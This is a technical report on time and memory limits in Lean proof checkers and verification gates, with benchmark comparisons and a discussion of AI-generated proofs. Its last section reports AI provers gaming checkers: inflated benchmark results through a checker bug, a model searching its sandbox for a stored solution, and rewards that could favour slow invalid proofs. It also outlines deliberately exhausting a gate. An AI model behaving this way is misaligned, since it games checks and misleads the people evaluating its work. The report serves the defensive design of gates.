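The heartbeat count can also miss work that moves to another thread. Miller warned that this might make the count unreliable, and current versions of Lean elaborate several declarations at once. In January 2025, a Mathlib user reported that the profiler showed 2.8 seconds for a declaration, while Lean's counting tool showed only 347 heartbeats. The most likely explanation is that most of the work happened where the tool wasn't counting.

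Even when the limit works as intended, it applies to one command or declaration at a time. De Moura confirmed to Dorais that splitting a long proof into lemmas would help it stay within the limit. For $n$ declarations, each with a limit of $L$, the total can reach $nL$. At the default setting, a file with a thousand theorems can use 200 million heartbeats without any theorem exceeding its limit.

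Lean does some of this splitting automatically, because it stores the proofs inside a definition as separate declarations. When Carneiro ran his checker on Mathlib in 2023, the definition `GradedModule.isModule` was one of the slow items he found. According to the discussion thread for *Lean4Lean*, the definition took 4.1 seconds to check, and its six stored proofs took between 3.0 and 3.3 seconds each. All seven would pass a limit of five seconds per declaration, although together they took 22.8 seconds.

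The same list shows why a low heartbeat count during the build doesn't guarantee a quick check. It contains 53 declarations that took more than a second, and hardly any are the large, tactic-heavy proofs that take the elaborator a long time, which Carneiro noted are easy for the kernel. Most of the slow declarations are in areas such as category theory, where the kernel has to confirm many definitional equalities. He suspected that in nearly all of them the kernel was unfolding something unnecessarily.

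### Memory that the count doesn't see

Heartbeats count memory allocations but don't measure their size. In 2022, Siddhartha Gadgil had a program that failed too often with a low limit and filled the memory with a high one. He asked whether 10 KB per heartbeat was a reasonable rule, so that a machine with 16 GB could allow a million heartbeats. De Moura said it depended on the program. One that keeps allocating and freeing memory can use many heartbeats but little memory, while one that allocates a few big blocks can use a lot of memory in few heartbeats.

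Large numbers can be blocks of this kind. In the series from the previous section, `s0` is 2 and each later definition squares the one before, so `s35` is $2^{2^{35}}$, which fills 4 GiB. Computing it takes 35 multiplications. Even if each caused a dozen small allocations, the total would be 420, less than half a heartbeat.

Ordinary checking can use up memory quickly too. These are figures for the official checker from Lean Kernel Arena, which needs about 92 MB even for a trivial file:

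| Test | Time | Memory |
|---|---|---|
| `gf3-matrix-product` | 1.82 s | 3.5 GB |
| `magma-list-deep-n36` | 35.5 s | 7.8 GB |
| `grind-field-kernel-cancel` | 25.8 s | 379 MB |
| `loop-unfolded-once-bad` | 14.2 s | 104 MB |

The last test uses hardly any memory, but the first fills it at nearly 2 GB per second of processor time. At that rate, a check could use more than 200 GB within a 120-second time limit. A time limit therefore can't replace a memory limit, whether it is set in seconds or heartbeats.

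### Settings and errors that behave unexpectedly

Some failures are safe but still lose valid proofs. In *maxHeartbeats ignored in some cases?*, Robert (2025) describes a timeout in a large formal description of the RISC-V processor design. Lean reported the timeout at 200,000 heartbeats, although the command that started Lean set the limit to 1 million and the file itself set it to 1 billion. Jovan Gerbscheid asked whether some part of Lean might divide the limit by five. This would fit the command's limit exactly, but would mean that Lean had ignored the file's. Kevin Buzzard guessed that the file's setting had expired at the end of a section. Robert had no small example to share, and the discussion ended without an answer.

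A timeout can also be hard for the surrounding program to handle. In *How to set tactic timeout in Lean 4?*, Yang (2023) asked for a way to limit a single tactic. Carneiro said there was none and that this was a big problem. Going over the global limit caused "a low level failure that can't be caught reliably".

Lean has since gained a reliable way to catch timeouts, but the change broke existing code. Qian's test program caught each timeout and continued in version 4.13.0, as intended, but in 4.14.0 the first timeout ended the run. Henrik Böving explained that programs now had to use a special function, `tryCatchRuntimeEx`, and the program worked again with it.

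If a gate handles many submissions in one Lean process, an update of this kind would let one slow proof stop all the other checks. The operator can avoid depending on such details by running each submission in its own process and monitoring it from outside that process.

### Lean4Lean's step limit

Carneiro gave Lean4Lean its step limit so that he could prove the checker correct in Lean. Lean accepts a recursive function for use in proofs only if it can verify that the recursion ends, so a checker that reduces terms without a step limit doesn't qualify.

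The remedy is to pass the function a number that goes down by one at each step. In simplified form:

```lean
def reduce : Nat → Expr → Except Error Expr
  | 0,     _ => .error .timeout
  | n + 1, e =>
    match step e with
    | none    => .ok e
    | some e' => reduce n e'
```

Here `step` performs one reduction step, or returns `none` if there is nothing left to reduce. The function always terminates because a natural number can decrease only finitely many times.

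Reduction remains sound when a limit cuts it short. If `reduce n e` succeeds and returns `r`, then `e` and `r` are definitionally equal. The proof is by induction on $n$. For $n = 0$, the function never succeeds, so there is nothing to prove. For $n + 1$, it either returns `e` itself or takes one legitimate step to a definitionally equal expression `e'` and continues with $n$. In the second case, the result equals `e'` by the induction hypothesis, so it also equals `e`. The proof doesn't assume that reduction would have ended without the limit.

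When he announced the checker, Carneiro said the step limit was the "cheat" in verifying Lean with Lean, given that Gödel's incompleteness theorems rule out some proofs of this kind. He distinguished two theorems: that the checker accepts only what follows from Lean's rules, and that those rules don't prove "false". He worried more about the first, because a large program has a lot of room for trivial errors. The later paper on *Lean4Lean* reports a proof that parts of the kernel are correct.

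The step limit guarantees that a check ends, but not that it ends soon. The first version allows 1,000 iterations per loop, so two nested loops can run a million iterations and three can run a billion. The checker can be slower than the official one on hard cases. It takes 11.5 seconds to check a valid test that the official checker finishes in 146 milliseconds, and 53.4 seconds to reject `loop-unfolded-once-bad`.

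A checker can also report a proof as rejected when it has only hit a step limit. Lean4Lean rejects six of the tests in Lean Kernel Arena, three valid and three invalid, after 775 to 782 milliseconds each, with about 245 MB of memory in use. The official checker takes 4.7 to 14.5 seconds on the same files and gives the right answer each time. The similar figures suggest that Lean4Lean fails at the same point in all six, possibly at a step limit, but the Arena doesn't give the cause. If a step limit is the cause, three of Lean4Lean's seven rejections of valid proofs are really timeouts, and its rejections of the three invalid ones are correct only by luck.

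### The limits a gate has to add

The operating system can enforce limits that don't depend on Lean's cooperation. A gate needs these:

| Outer limit | What it stops |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Loops, waiting and sleeping |
| Processor time for all processes together | Work spread over many threads or child processes |
| Memory, including swap space | Large numbers and growing caches |
| Disk space | Build output and export files that fill the disk |
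| A separate process for each submission | Crashes that would end other checks |

Limits on elapsed time and processor time catch different problems. A program that sleeps for a day uses almost no processor time, while one with many threads can use minutes of it in a few seconds. The processor-time limit should apply to the whole group of processes, because the basic Unix limit is per process and a hostile build can start as many processes as the system allows.

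The operator should limit the memory that the processes actually use. The older Unix limit on address space works poorly for Lean because Lean maps its compiled library files into memory, and these count towards the address space even if the check never reads most of them.

Comparator's instructions already start it through `systemd-run`, a Linux tool that runs a program under restrictions, but use this only to block Unix sockets, which let programs on the same machine communicate. The operator can add limits to the same command:

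```
--property=RuntimeMaxSec=600
--property=MemoryMax=16G
--property=MemorySwapMax=0
```

This stops the whole run after ten minutes or if it needs more than 16 GB. But Comparator builds the submission and checks the proof in the same run, so a slow build leaves less time for the check, and the operator can't easily tell which stage was too slow. According to Reservoir, Comparator doesn't rebuild a solution if it receives a complete build from elsewhere. An operator can therefore build each submission in an isolated environment with its own limits, then give the check the full ten minutes.

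The check needs limits even after a safe build. Comparator replays the proof inside its own process. Its developers consider this safe because anything that made the kernel accept a false proof there would also work in a separate process. That reasoning doesn't address resource exhaustion. If the kernel overflows the stack or runs out of memory, Comparator crashes too, and only an outside program can record what happened.

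*Subprocess per measurement* describes a benchmarking tool for Lean that runs each measurement in a child process, while a second thread in the parent checks every 25 milliseconds whether the child has finished. If the deadline passes first, the thread records that it is about to kill the child, then kills it. The parent records these timeouts separately from runs that ended with an error. A lock prevents the thread from killing a process after the child has ended, when the system may already have given the child's process ID to another program. A proof-checking gate could use the same design to record timeouts separately from rejections.

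Axiom runs Comparator in a Docker container, which applies the caller's limits from outside. The 4,096 MB memory limit in its example would be enough for most of the Arena's tests, but not for the 1.2 MB file on which the official checker used 7.8 GB.

These limits have no natural size. Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "mathlib"* allows 68.7 minutes, about twice as long as the official checker takes. An operator can similarly measure known proofs of the expected kind and add a margin. The total memory used by simultaneous checks also has to fit the machine. Carneiro once had to limit the number of threads on his computer because it was building 12 copies of Mathlib in memory at once. Running 12 Mathlib checks at the official checker's 9.9 GB each would take about 119 GB.

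If the operator can set a heartbeat limit for the replay, it should be low enough that a slow proof normally reaches it before the outer limits. Most timeouts will then be reproducible, and the wall-clock limit will matter only for work that the heartbeat count misses.

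## The same proof in different checkers

Whether it is fair to refuse a proof that times out depends partly on whether other checkers are also slow on it. The Lean Kernel Arena runs 36 checkers on the same files, so it provides good evidence on this. In November 2026, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis served as a much larger test for several of the same checkers.

### How the Arena measures

Joachim Breitner, who works on Lean, opened the Lean Kernel Arena in January 2026. According to its discussion thread, it had five checkers by late February, and running all of them on every test took six hours on a rather weak virtual machine. According to *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026), the number of checkers grew because AI models had become very good at finding bugs in Lean's kernel and the other checkers. Lean's developers therefore encouraged people to write more checkers, hoping that a bug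 in one would be absent from the others.

Thirteen of the 36 checkers are written in Rust and seven in Lean. The rest include two in Haskell and one in assembly language. The 36 are not all independent programs, since two are versions of the official checker and several others are variants of each other.

Of the Arena's 247 tests with a known answer, nine are larger exports of libraries and projects, such as Mathlib. Another 141 are tutorial tests, each about a single feature of Lean's type system, and 46 compare performance. The other 51 cover special cases, such as forged rules for recursion.

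The Arena calculates a run's time by counting the instructions the processor executes and assuming a fixed speed of six billion per second. The official checker's 33.7 minutes on Mathlib therefore represent about 12 trillion instructions. Other programs running on the same machine hardly affect the count. But spreading a checker's work over several threads doesn't reduce its calculated time, and an instruction that waits for memory counts the same as one that doesn't. Lean Kernel Arena's *Rounds* still warns that timings depend on the machine and that results are comparable only within one round of testing.

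Each test also has a time limit. The test pages list these limits without explaining them, and no fixed multiple of the official checker's time fits:

| Test | Official checker | Time limit | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| `args-before-unfold` | 40.3 ms | 40 s | about 1,000 |
| `app-lam` | 4.87 s | 70 s | 14 |
| `std` | 1.85 min | 10 min | 5 |
| `mathlib` | 33.7 min | 68.7 min | 2 |

The limit for Lean's standard library comes from Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "std"*. The limits seem to include a minimum allowance for small files and a margin that shrinks as files get larger. How slow a checker must be to time out therefore varies by row. On `args-before-unfold`, it has to be about a thousand times slower than the official checker, but on Mathlib it only has to be twice as slow.

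### Mathlib in one minute or in fifty-three

Of the 36 checkers, 25 accept Mathlib. The fastest, nano-lean, takes 63.0 seconds and the slowest, tenet-hs, takes 53.5 minutes, about 51 times as long. The official checker is the twentieth fastest. Memory use varies less, from 2.5 GB for kefir to 13.4 GB for eink0rn.

With the ten-minute limit in the draft rules for the IMO Grand Challenge, 11 of these checkers would accept Mathlib and 14 would time out, even though all of them would be checking the same valid file.

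Some of the spread is unrelated to a checker's algorithm. The Arena lists kefir and kefir-wasm with the same version of the source code. The second is presumably compiled to WebAssembly, a portable format that runs in browsers. It takes 34 percent longer than kefir on Mathlib but about 57 times as long on the tiny `args-before-unfold`, most likely because it is slow to start. Similarly, pestka checks a valid file called `gf3-matrix-product` in about one second, while its counterpart pestka-wasm runs out of time.

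Programming choices also affect speed. Chris Bailey's checker, nanoda, checked Mathlib almost twice as fast as the official kernel. He said nanoda can use simpler data structures and memory management because checking is its only job. He also suspected that its way of numbering variables helps with caching, but called that more speculative.

Other checkers are faster because they skip comparisons. Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "sonanoda"* describes an experimental copy of nanoda with a shortcut for proofs that appear as arguments. When a checker compares $f(a, h, b)$ with $f(a', h', b')$, where $h$ and $h'$ are proofs, and has already established that both expressions are well typed, it only has to compare $a$ with $a'$ and $b$ with $b'$. If those match, $h$ and $h'$ must prove the same statement, and Lean treats proofs of the same statement as equal. In the round reported on its page, sonanoda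 checked the Cedar file in 41 percent less time than the official checker.

### Fourteen seconds or one millisecond

The largest difference in the Arena is on a valid 111 KB file called `proj-applied-struct`. The official checker takes 14.0 seconds and uses 1.4 GB of memory. Nano-lean finishes in about 1.2 milliseconds, which is 11,318 times as fast.

Most of the times fall into two clusters. Eleven checkers are at least 2,000 times as fast as the official one, and another eleven take between 28 percent less time and 67 percent more. The other five that accept the file fall in neither cluster. The fast group must be using a shortcut that the others lack, because general speed doesn't explain the gap. Nanoda is twice as fast as the official checker on Mathlib but takes almost 13 seconds here. According to Lean Kernel Arena's *Checker "kiota"*, kiota takes 6.14 milliseconds, although it is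 slower than the official checker on Mathlib.

In Lean, a structure is a record with several named parts, and a projection picks out one of them. Suppose the checker has to compare `s.f a` with `t.f b`, where each side takes a function out of a structure and applies it to an argument. The checker could compute `s` and `t` until their parts appear, take out the two functions and run them. Judging by the file's name, the shortcut is to compare `s` with `t` and `a` with `b` first. If both pairs match, the two sides are equal and the checker doesn't have to compute anything.

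An invalid version of the file, `proj-applied-struct-arg-bad`, supports this explanation. Its name suggests that the two arguments differ. If they do, the checker still has to do the computation after comparing them. Kiota takes 2.64 seconds to reject this file, about 430 times as long as it takes to accept the valid one. Nano-lean also takes about 2.6 seconds.

One of Lean Kernel Arena's simpler tests of the same idea is *Test "perf/identical-nesting"*, in which both sides of an equation apply the function $f_4$ from Courant and Leroy's example thirty times. A checker that compares the identical sides before unfolding them finishes almost immediately, while one that unfolds them first can take exponential time. The official checker takes 32.5 milliseconds, and the one written in TeX takes 21 seconds.

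In Lean Kernel Arena's *Test "perf/unroll-versus-evaluate"*, as in the earlier powers-of-two example, unfolding one side once turns it into the other, while evaluating both takes far longer. The official checker and most others choose unfolding in this test.

The two versions of `proj-applied-struct` also affect whether a timeout is evidence against a proof:

| | Valid file | Invalid file |
|---|---|---|
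| Official checker | accepts after 14.0 s | rejects after 4.69 s |
| Nano-lean | accepts after 1.2 ms | rejects after about 2.6 s |

With a ten-second limit, the official checker times out on the valid proof and rejects the invalid one. With a one-second limit, nano-lean accepts the valid proof and times out on the invalid one. So if a timeout is evidence about whether a proof is valid, the checker determines how strong that evidence is and whether it counts for or against the proof.

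A shortcut can also stop working after a small change to the proof. The Arena has two valid files, `unfold-before-literal` and `unfold-before-literal-fallback`, which differ by about a tenth of a kilobyte. The official checker takes 14.5 seconds on each. Rpylean, a checker written in Python, accepts the first in about 1.4 milliseconds and times out on the second. Pestka takes about 4 milliseconds on the first and 14 seconds on the second, while kefir takes less than 4 milliseconds on both. An author who tested a proof only with rpylean would not know that a slightly different version might never pass.

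### Fast checkers that lose to the official one

Switching to a faster checker doesn't make every proof faster. Each checker in this table beats the official one on Mathlib but is slower on the test shown:

| Test | Official checker | Other checker | Its speed on Mathlib, relative to the official checker |
|---|---|---|---|
| `gf3-matrix-product` | 1.82 s | mathgraph, 3.2 s | 23 times as fast |
| `prop-struct-projections` | 104 ms | sokonanoda, 135 ms | 23 times as fast |
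| `shift-cascade` | 50.8 ms | nanobruijn, 0.26 s | 2.6 times as fast |
| `let-fold` | 62.8 ms | nanoda, 1.9 s | 2.1 times as fast |
| `fueled-chain` | 134 ms | eink0rn, 10 s | 1.1 times as fast |

The first two losses are small, but the last two could easily turn an acceptance into a timeout if the operator set the time limit by measuring the official checker. Updating a checker can also make a test slower. Compared with the current release, the official checker's November nightly build takes 19 percent less time on Mathlib but 29 percent more on `gf3-matrix-product`.

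A fast checker can also time out on a large file. Eink0rn, which is written in Haskell, does so on a 669 MB export named after the checker con-leche. The official checker accepts that file in 3.6 minutes.

Lazylean gives the right answer on all 46 performance tests and beats the official checker on 44 of them, often by a factor of three or more. Yet it runs out of time on Mathlib, Lean's standard library and two other large exports. Success on small tests built around known weaknesses is evidently a poor guide to how a checker will handle a large library.

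Little of the slowness on the performance tests comes from the proofs themselves. The official checker takes up to 35.5 seconds on a single test, but nano-lean finishes each of the 46 tests in under 2.7 seconds and gives no wrong verdict anywhere in the Arena. An operator who rejected these files as slow would mostly be penalising their authors for the choice of checker.

That conclusion doesn't extend to every slow proof, because the tests are a biased sample. A test is only useful for comparing speeds if some checker finishes it, so a benchmark is unlikely to include a proof that no checker can finish, such as the `rfl` proof of the Ackermann theorem, with its $2^{65536}$ additions.

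### Checking the proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026, the mathematician Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the zeros of the zeta function, which are closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers. The proof is a Lean library of 17 million lines in 175,187 modules, or separate source files. Its export file is 61.6 GB, about ten times the size of Mathlib's.

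Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, recorded the checks as they ran that day. This is how they stood at the last update, at 22:05 UTC:

| Checker and input | Outcome | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Official checker, module by module | Accepted all 175,187 | Finished about 18:17 |
| Nanoda, full export | Accepted | 27 min 42 s on 80 threads |
| Con-leche, current version, full export | Accepted | 3 min 15 s on 64 threads |
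| Lean4Lean, module by module | Accepted all, five of them only with a higher step limit | Finished about 21:55 |
| Official checker, full export | Still running | One thread |
| Con-leche and con-ron, versions bundled with Lean 4.36 | Declined | |
| Lean4Lean, version bundled with Lean 4.36 | Could not read the library | |

The official checker had accepted every module of the proof by early evening, but almost four hours later it still had not finished checking the same proof exported as one file. Modules can be checked separately, so the operator can spread them over many processors, but the official checker works through an export on a single thread.

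The export was still worth checking, because a replay of modules reads files produced by a build. Malicious code in the proof's source can't reach checks on the export, as the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) points out.

The long run wasn't a sign of trouble. If the official checker's time grew in proportion to file size, the export would take it about

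$$33.7\ \text{min} \times \frac{61.6}{5.9} \approx 352\ \text{min},$$

or just under six hours. Nanoda must have started on the export at about 18:38, so an official run that began at the same time would have ended after midnight. The Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof at 13:55 UTC the next day, and they list the official kernel among the checkers that had by then checked the export. Had someone imposed a one-hour limit on that run, it would have ended in a timeout on a correct proof of one of the most famous statements in mathematics.

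Nanoda and con-leche make an interesting pair. In the Arena they are about equally fast on Mathlib, at 16.0 and 17.0 minutes. On the Riemann proof, the total time across all threads was

$$27.7 \times 80 = 2{,}216 \ \text{thread-minutes for nanoda}, \qquad 3.25 \times 64 = 208 \ \text{for con-leche}.$$

That is a factor of more than ten. The comparison is rough, because threads can spend much of their time waiting and the version of con-leche differed from the one in the Arena. Still, nobody could have predicted a gap this large from the Mathlib figures.

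Memory would have been an obstacle for many gates. Sutherland advises having roughly 100 GB available to repeat the checks with Comparator, or about 50 GB for con-leche alone. The 16 GB limit in Comparator's example command would have killed either run.

The bundled versions of con-leche and con-ron stopped for a different reason. The proof contains a reflexive inductive type, in which a value can be built from a function that returns other values of the same type, such as a tree node with a separate branch for every natural number. Those versions didn't support the type, so they returned exit code 2. Sutherland recorded this as "declined" and noted that it was not a rejection. The current version of con-leche accepted the proof the same evening, and con-ron had checked it too by the next day, according to the communities' statement. Both checkers come with a formal proof that they can't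 accept a false proof, so labeling the result "rejected" would have made it look as if the most trusted checkers had found a fault in a correct proof.

The five modules that Lean4Lean couldn't finish at first contained calculations that the author had left to the kernel, using a tactic called `decide +kernel`. Lean4Lean reported a "deterministic timeout" for each, and all five passed when Sutherland reran them with a higher step limit. That is one module in about 35,000, which sounds negligible. But a proof is accepted only if all its modules are. If such stops occurred at random, the chance that a proof with $n$ modules would avoid them all would be

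$$\left(1 - \frac{1}{35{,}037}\right)^n,$$

which is about 97 percent for a thousand modules and 0.7 percent for 175,187. Real stops aren't random, since they depend on what a module computes. Even so, a limit that almost never affects small submissions can be nearly certain to affect a very large one.

### Rejections that may be timeouts

Sutherland could raise the limit because Lean4Lean's message gave the reason for stopping. The Arena's results table has no such detail. It lists Lean4Lean as wrongly rejecting seven valid files, and the times suggest that many or all of these rejections are really step limits:

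| Valid file | Official checker accepts after | Lean4Lean rejects after |
|---|---|---|
| `navier-stokes-euler` | 11.2 min | 76.4 s |
| `reachability` | 23.5 s | 1.01 s |
| `ite-taken-branch` | 19.4 s | 0.96 s |
| `unfold-before-literal` | 14.5 s | 0.78 s |
| `unfold-before-literal-fallback` | 14.5 s | 0.78 s |
| `proj-applied-struct` | 14.0 s | 0.78 s |
| `proj-app-lazy-delta` | 2.08 s | 0.90 s |

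Lean4Lean follows the official checker's methods closely and usually takes somewhat longer, such as 20 percent longer on Mathlib. But in all seven cases here, it stopped well before the official checker reached its answer.

The case is strongest for the three files with nearly identical times, which belong to the group of six described in the previous section. `ite-taken-branch` also has a related invalid file. The official checker uses 1.7 GB of memory on each of these two files, while Lean4Lean rejects both in under a second with about 100 MB, so Lean4Lean can't have done the same computation. There is less evidence for the two larger files. Lean4Lean may have reached its limit on a single theorem, or it may lack a rule that the theorem needs.

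This evidence is not conclusive, because a checker that is missing a rule can also fail early. Rerunning the seven files with a higher step limit, as Sutherland did with the five modules, would resolve most of the uncertainty. If a file then passed, its original rejection was a timeout, but if it failed again with a different error, the cause would be something other than the step limit.

The label affects the Arena's ranking, which sorts checkers by wrong rejections before speed. Lean4Lean is currently 26th of 36. If all seven results counted as declined, it would have no wrong verdicts and would move to 20th based on its Mathlib time.

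In a gate, the same confusion could do more harm. If the operator of a gate for the Riemann proof had used Lean4Lean with its default settings and recorded every error as a rejection, the log would have contained five rejections of a correct proof. Someone would have had to look for a mathematical mistake that didn't exist. A checker can prevent this by returning a separate exit code when it reaches its limit. If it doesn't, the operator can search its error messages for "deterministic timeout" before recording a verdict.

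## Whether generated proofs could exhaust a gate

A gate that checks a few proofs a day can tolerate an occasional timeout. But AI provers submit thousands at a time, so even a small share of slow proofs can tie up most of the machines. A generator might produce such proofs by accident, because its training never penalised slowness, or because someone wants to block the gate. Accidental slowness is well documented. The evidence that training favours slow proofs is indirect, and there seems to be no report yet of anyone deliberately using a generator to exhaust a gate.

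### What one slow proof in a hundred costs

Suppose a normal check takes 10 seconds, the limit is one hour, and 1 percent of submissions reach it. The mean time per submission is

$$0.99 \times 10 + 0.01 \times 3600 = 9.9 + 36 = 45.9 \text{ seconds}.$$

The slow 1 percent accounts for 36 of the 45.9 seconds, or 78 percent of capacity. With a thousand submissions an hour, the gate needs about 13 workers (processes that each check one proof at a time) instead of 3. The result depends heavily on the limit:

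| Share that reaches the limit | Capacity used by slow proofs, one-hour limit | Workers, one-hour limit | Workers, one-minute limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 26% | 4 | 3 |
| 1% | 78% | 13 | 3 |
| 5% | 95% | 53 | 4 |
| 10% | 98% | 103 | 5 |

With the one-hour limit, slow proofs take half the capacity once about one submission in 360 reaches it.

Waiting times suffer even more than the number of workers suggests. For a single worker with submissions arriving at random, queueing theory gives the mean wait as

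$$\frac{\rho}{1-\rho} \cdot \frac{E[S^2]}{2\,E[S]},$$

where $S$ is the time a check takes and $\rho$ is the share of time the worker is busy. If every check takes 10 seconds and the worker is busy half the time, the mean wait is 5 seconds. If 1 percent of checks take an hour, it is about 23 minutes at the same level of use, because squaring the checking time gives the long checks enormous weight. More workers shorten the wait, since one slow proof then blocks only part of the gate.

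### Limits and timeout rates in current systems

Recent AI provers use time limits between a few seconds and twenty minutes, and training runs tend to have the shortest. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) allowed 15 seconds per proof. *Learning Lean Feedback for Efficient Proof-Candidate Evaluation on GPUs* (Milikic, Bamas and colleagues, 2026) allowed 60 seconds in training. To collect a benchmark, it allowed 180 seconds per command and 800,000 heartbeats, four times Lean's default. *Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (2026) used both a 120-second limit and a 400,000-heartbeat limit.

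Systems that let a model work on one problem for a long time allow more checking time. *Lean Graph Search for Formal Theorem Proving* (2026) allows 600 seconds per check. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) allows 600 seconds for a snippet and 1,200 for the main file. *LARK* (2026), a pipeline that verifies AI-written code for graphics processors, limits each check to 150 seconds but permits 40 checks per agent turn, so a single turn could use 100 minutes. Few of these systems report a memory limit, but *Lean on Vampire Proofs* (2026), which translates the output of a conventional automated prover into Lean, gives each check 300 seconds, one core and 16 GB of memory.

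The best data on timeout rates come from Milikic and colleagues and from *AXLE* (Xin, Schneidman and colleagues, 2026), which describes Axiom's Lean service. The service has handled over 500 million requests.

| Workload | Limit | Reached the limit | Treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published competition proofs, compiled by AXLE | 150 s | 5 of 5,000 (0.1%) | Counted separately |
| Benchmark attempts, Milikic and colleagues | 180 s per command | 418 of 81,660 (0.5%) | Left out of the data |
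| Training attempts, Milikic and colleagues | 60 s | 870 of 24,576 (3.5%) | No reward |
| Requests to AXLE, rechecked with Comparator | 600 s | 62 of 1,000 (6.2%) | Inconclusive |

The 0.1 percent figure is probably too low for a gate, because the proofs came from a collection of files published as compiling. A gate would receive proofs more like the raw attempts of a model in training.

Comparator has the highest timeout rate despite having the longest time limit, mainly because it reloads the imported libraries and rechecks their declarations for every request. Its median time was 95.7 seconds, and the 62 requests that reached its limit used about a quarter of its total running time. The proofs themselves are not the main reason, since AXLE's own strict checker, `verify_proof`, returned a verdict on all 1,000 requests, usually within a second.

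Developers also differ in how they treat timeouts. h1 rejects a proof if its final validation times out, but handles failures of the Lean process separately. *Lean Graph Search* keeps infrastructure failures out of its record of failed attempts, and *Repair, Retry* reruns the check after such failures. Differences in success rates between these systems therefore also reflect their timeout rules.

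### How many would have passed

Milikic and colleagues reran their 870 timeouts with a limit of 600 seconds, ten times the original. Of these, 797 finished and 73 were still running at the new limit. Among those that finished, 463 proofs (58.1 percent) were valid and 334 were invalid. The valid proofs had received no reward when they first timed out.

A timeout was slight evidence against a proof. Leaving out the 73 unresolved cases, about 3.0 percent of valid proofs and 3.8 percent of invalid ones had timed out. Even if all 73 were valid, only 61.6 percent of the timed-out attempts would be valid, compared with 63.9 percent of those that finished within the first minute. Still, an operator who treated these timeouts as refutations would have been wrong more often than right.

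This is one experiment with one prover, and the share of valid proofs will differ elsewhere. It suggests that a tenfold increase in the limit resolves most ordinary timeouts. But if the 73 unresolved attempts, 0.3 percent of the total, all ran to a one-hour limit, they would add 10.7 seconds to the mean check time, which is more than a normal check takes.

### Slow by accident

*Lean Refactor* (2026) gives an example of an honest proof that is slow to check. The problem, from an American mathematics competition, is to find $a - d$ given four equations about natural numbers. One proof shows that $b$ is at most 525 and then has Lean go through the possible values, running some of its slowest tactics on hundreds of cases. Another derives the four numbers in over 130 lines of explicit arithmetic, and Lean compiles it more than 20 times faster.

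A model that writes the short version is behaving normally, since people also try a heavy tactic before thinking a proof through. But most of the extra computation happens in the elaborator. Most of the timeout rates above likewise come from compiling source files, so they are weak evidence about a gate that receives only finished proof terms. The clearest case of a proof accidentally exceeding a kernel's limits is still the Riemann proof, where five modules with large calculations exceeded Lean4Lean's step limit.

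### Slowness that training doesn't penalise

Many provers learn by reinforcement learning, in which a model generates proofs and receives a reward for those that pass. *Leanabell-Prover* (2025) gives the reward if Lean validates the whole proof. With a 60-second limit, this kind of reward is the same for a proof that takes 50 seconds as for one that takes half a second.

Such training does seem to produce bloated proofs. *LeanPolish* (2026) reports that provers trained only on success write long ones, and *ProofOptimizer* (2025) calls them "correct but excessively long and inscrutable". *ProofOptimizer* shortened one proof of a university competition problem from 1,097 tokens to 76. But length is a poor guide to checking time, since only 28 percent of the shortened proofs ran at least 1.5 times faster. Checking times that rose during a training run would be better evidence.

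The time limit also works as a penalty, because a proof that exceeds it gets no credit. Kim and Yun compared limits of 5, 10, 15 and 30 seconds and got the best overall results with 15. They think that discarding slow proofs pushed the model towards shorter and more efficient ones. But Milikic and colleagues got a lower success rate on single attempts with a 13-second limit (59.8 percent) than with a 60-second one (62.4 percent). The two studies used different models, hardware and kinds of output, so their results don't contradict each other, but they make it hard to recommend a number. The number matters less than how the gate's limit compares with the one the generator was trained or run under. A proof developed with h1's twenty-minute limit can easily fail at a gate that allows five minutes.

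Training could directly reward proofs that are slow to check. To save time, Milikic and colleagues built a second reward system in which a neural network predicts the verdict for any proof that Lean hasn't finished checking after about 90 seconds of work on the batch. The network wrongly accepted 17.8 percent of invalid proofs early in training and 28.9 percent later. An invalid proof could therefore earn a reward if its check was slow, but not if Lean rejected it in time. A model could in principle learn to exploit this, but there is no sign that theirs did, since Lean still supplied about 43 percent of the verdicts at each of the three points they examined.

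A similar incentive arises if a rejected proof loses points and a timeout scores zero. Developers can avoid it by never scoring a timeout higher than a rejection. They can also reward speed directly. Lean Refactor Arena's *Contributing* asks for proofs that use many heartbeats, so that the benchmark can measure reductions in the computation needed to compile a proof as well as in its length.

### Slow on purpose

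A submitter could deliberately exhaust a gate using only the techniques described in earlier sections. The `rfl` proof of the Ackermann theorem takes a few lines, and a term that reduces to itself isn't much longer. In the example gate with 13 workers and a one-hour limit, 13 such submissions an hour would keep every worker busy.

The attacker gains little directly, because the slow proofs don't get through either. A person might still want to delay rivals' entries in a competition or sabotage a software update by holding it up. An AI system would need some reason to value the delay, such as an instruction to cause it or a rule that relaxes the check when the queue is full.

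Breitner wrote on 3 December 2026 that he had not yet seen an AI agent try to exploit bugs in Lean unless someone had explicitly asked it to. He had seen only publicity stunts that made an agent look sneaky, and he called the concern theoretical. His remark is about agents getting false proofs accepted, but since that would benefit an agent far more than causing a timeout, it is also mild evidence against deliberate exhaustion.

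Models have nonetheless taken shortcuts that nobody asked for. DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had inflated benchmark results because a bug kept Lean from reporting some unfinished proofs. After this incident, Rute (2025) started a discussion, *A better Lean checker*, in which the developer of the checking tool SafeVerify argued that reinforcement learning is likely to find any flaw in a checker if the model explores enough. Moalla and colleagues also saw a model use Lean like a command line to search the sandbox's files for a stored solution. They then told the model that the sandbox contained none. Neither case involved exhausting the checker, but both are reasons not to rely on models behaving well.

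### What Lean's documentation covers

The validation guide in The Lean Language Reference counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as malicious. It recommends Comparator with a sandbox as the gold standard for serious risks, such as proof marketplaces and high-reward competitions.

The guide lists what each level of checking protects against: unfinished proofs, added axioms, faulty tactics, and code that slips unchecked theorems past the kernel. It also lists the assumptions that remain even with Comparator, which are that Lean's logic and kernel are sound, Comparator's own code is correct, the sandbox is safe, and the theorem is stated correctly. Neither list mentions time, memory or denial of service, although the manual mentions endless type checking elsewhere. The guide describes Comparator as using only the official kernel, so it predates the option to add nanoda, and a later edition may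 cover more.

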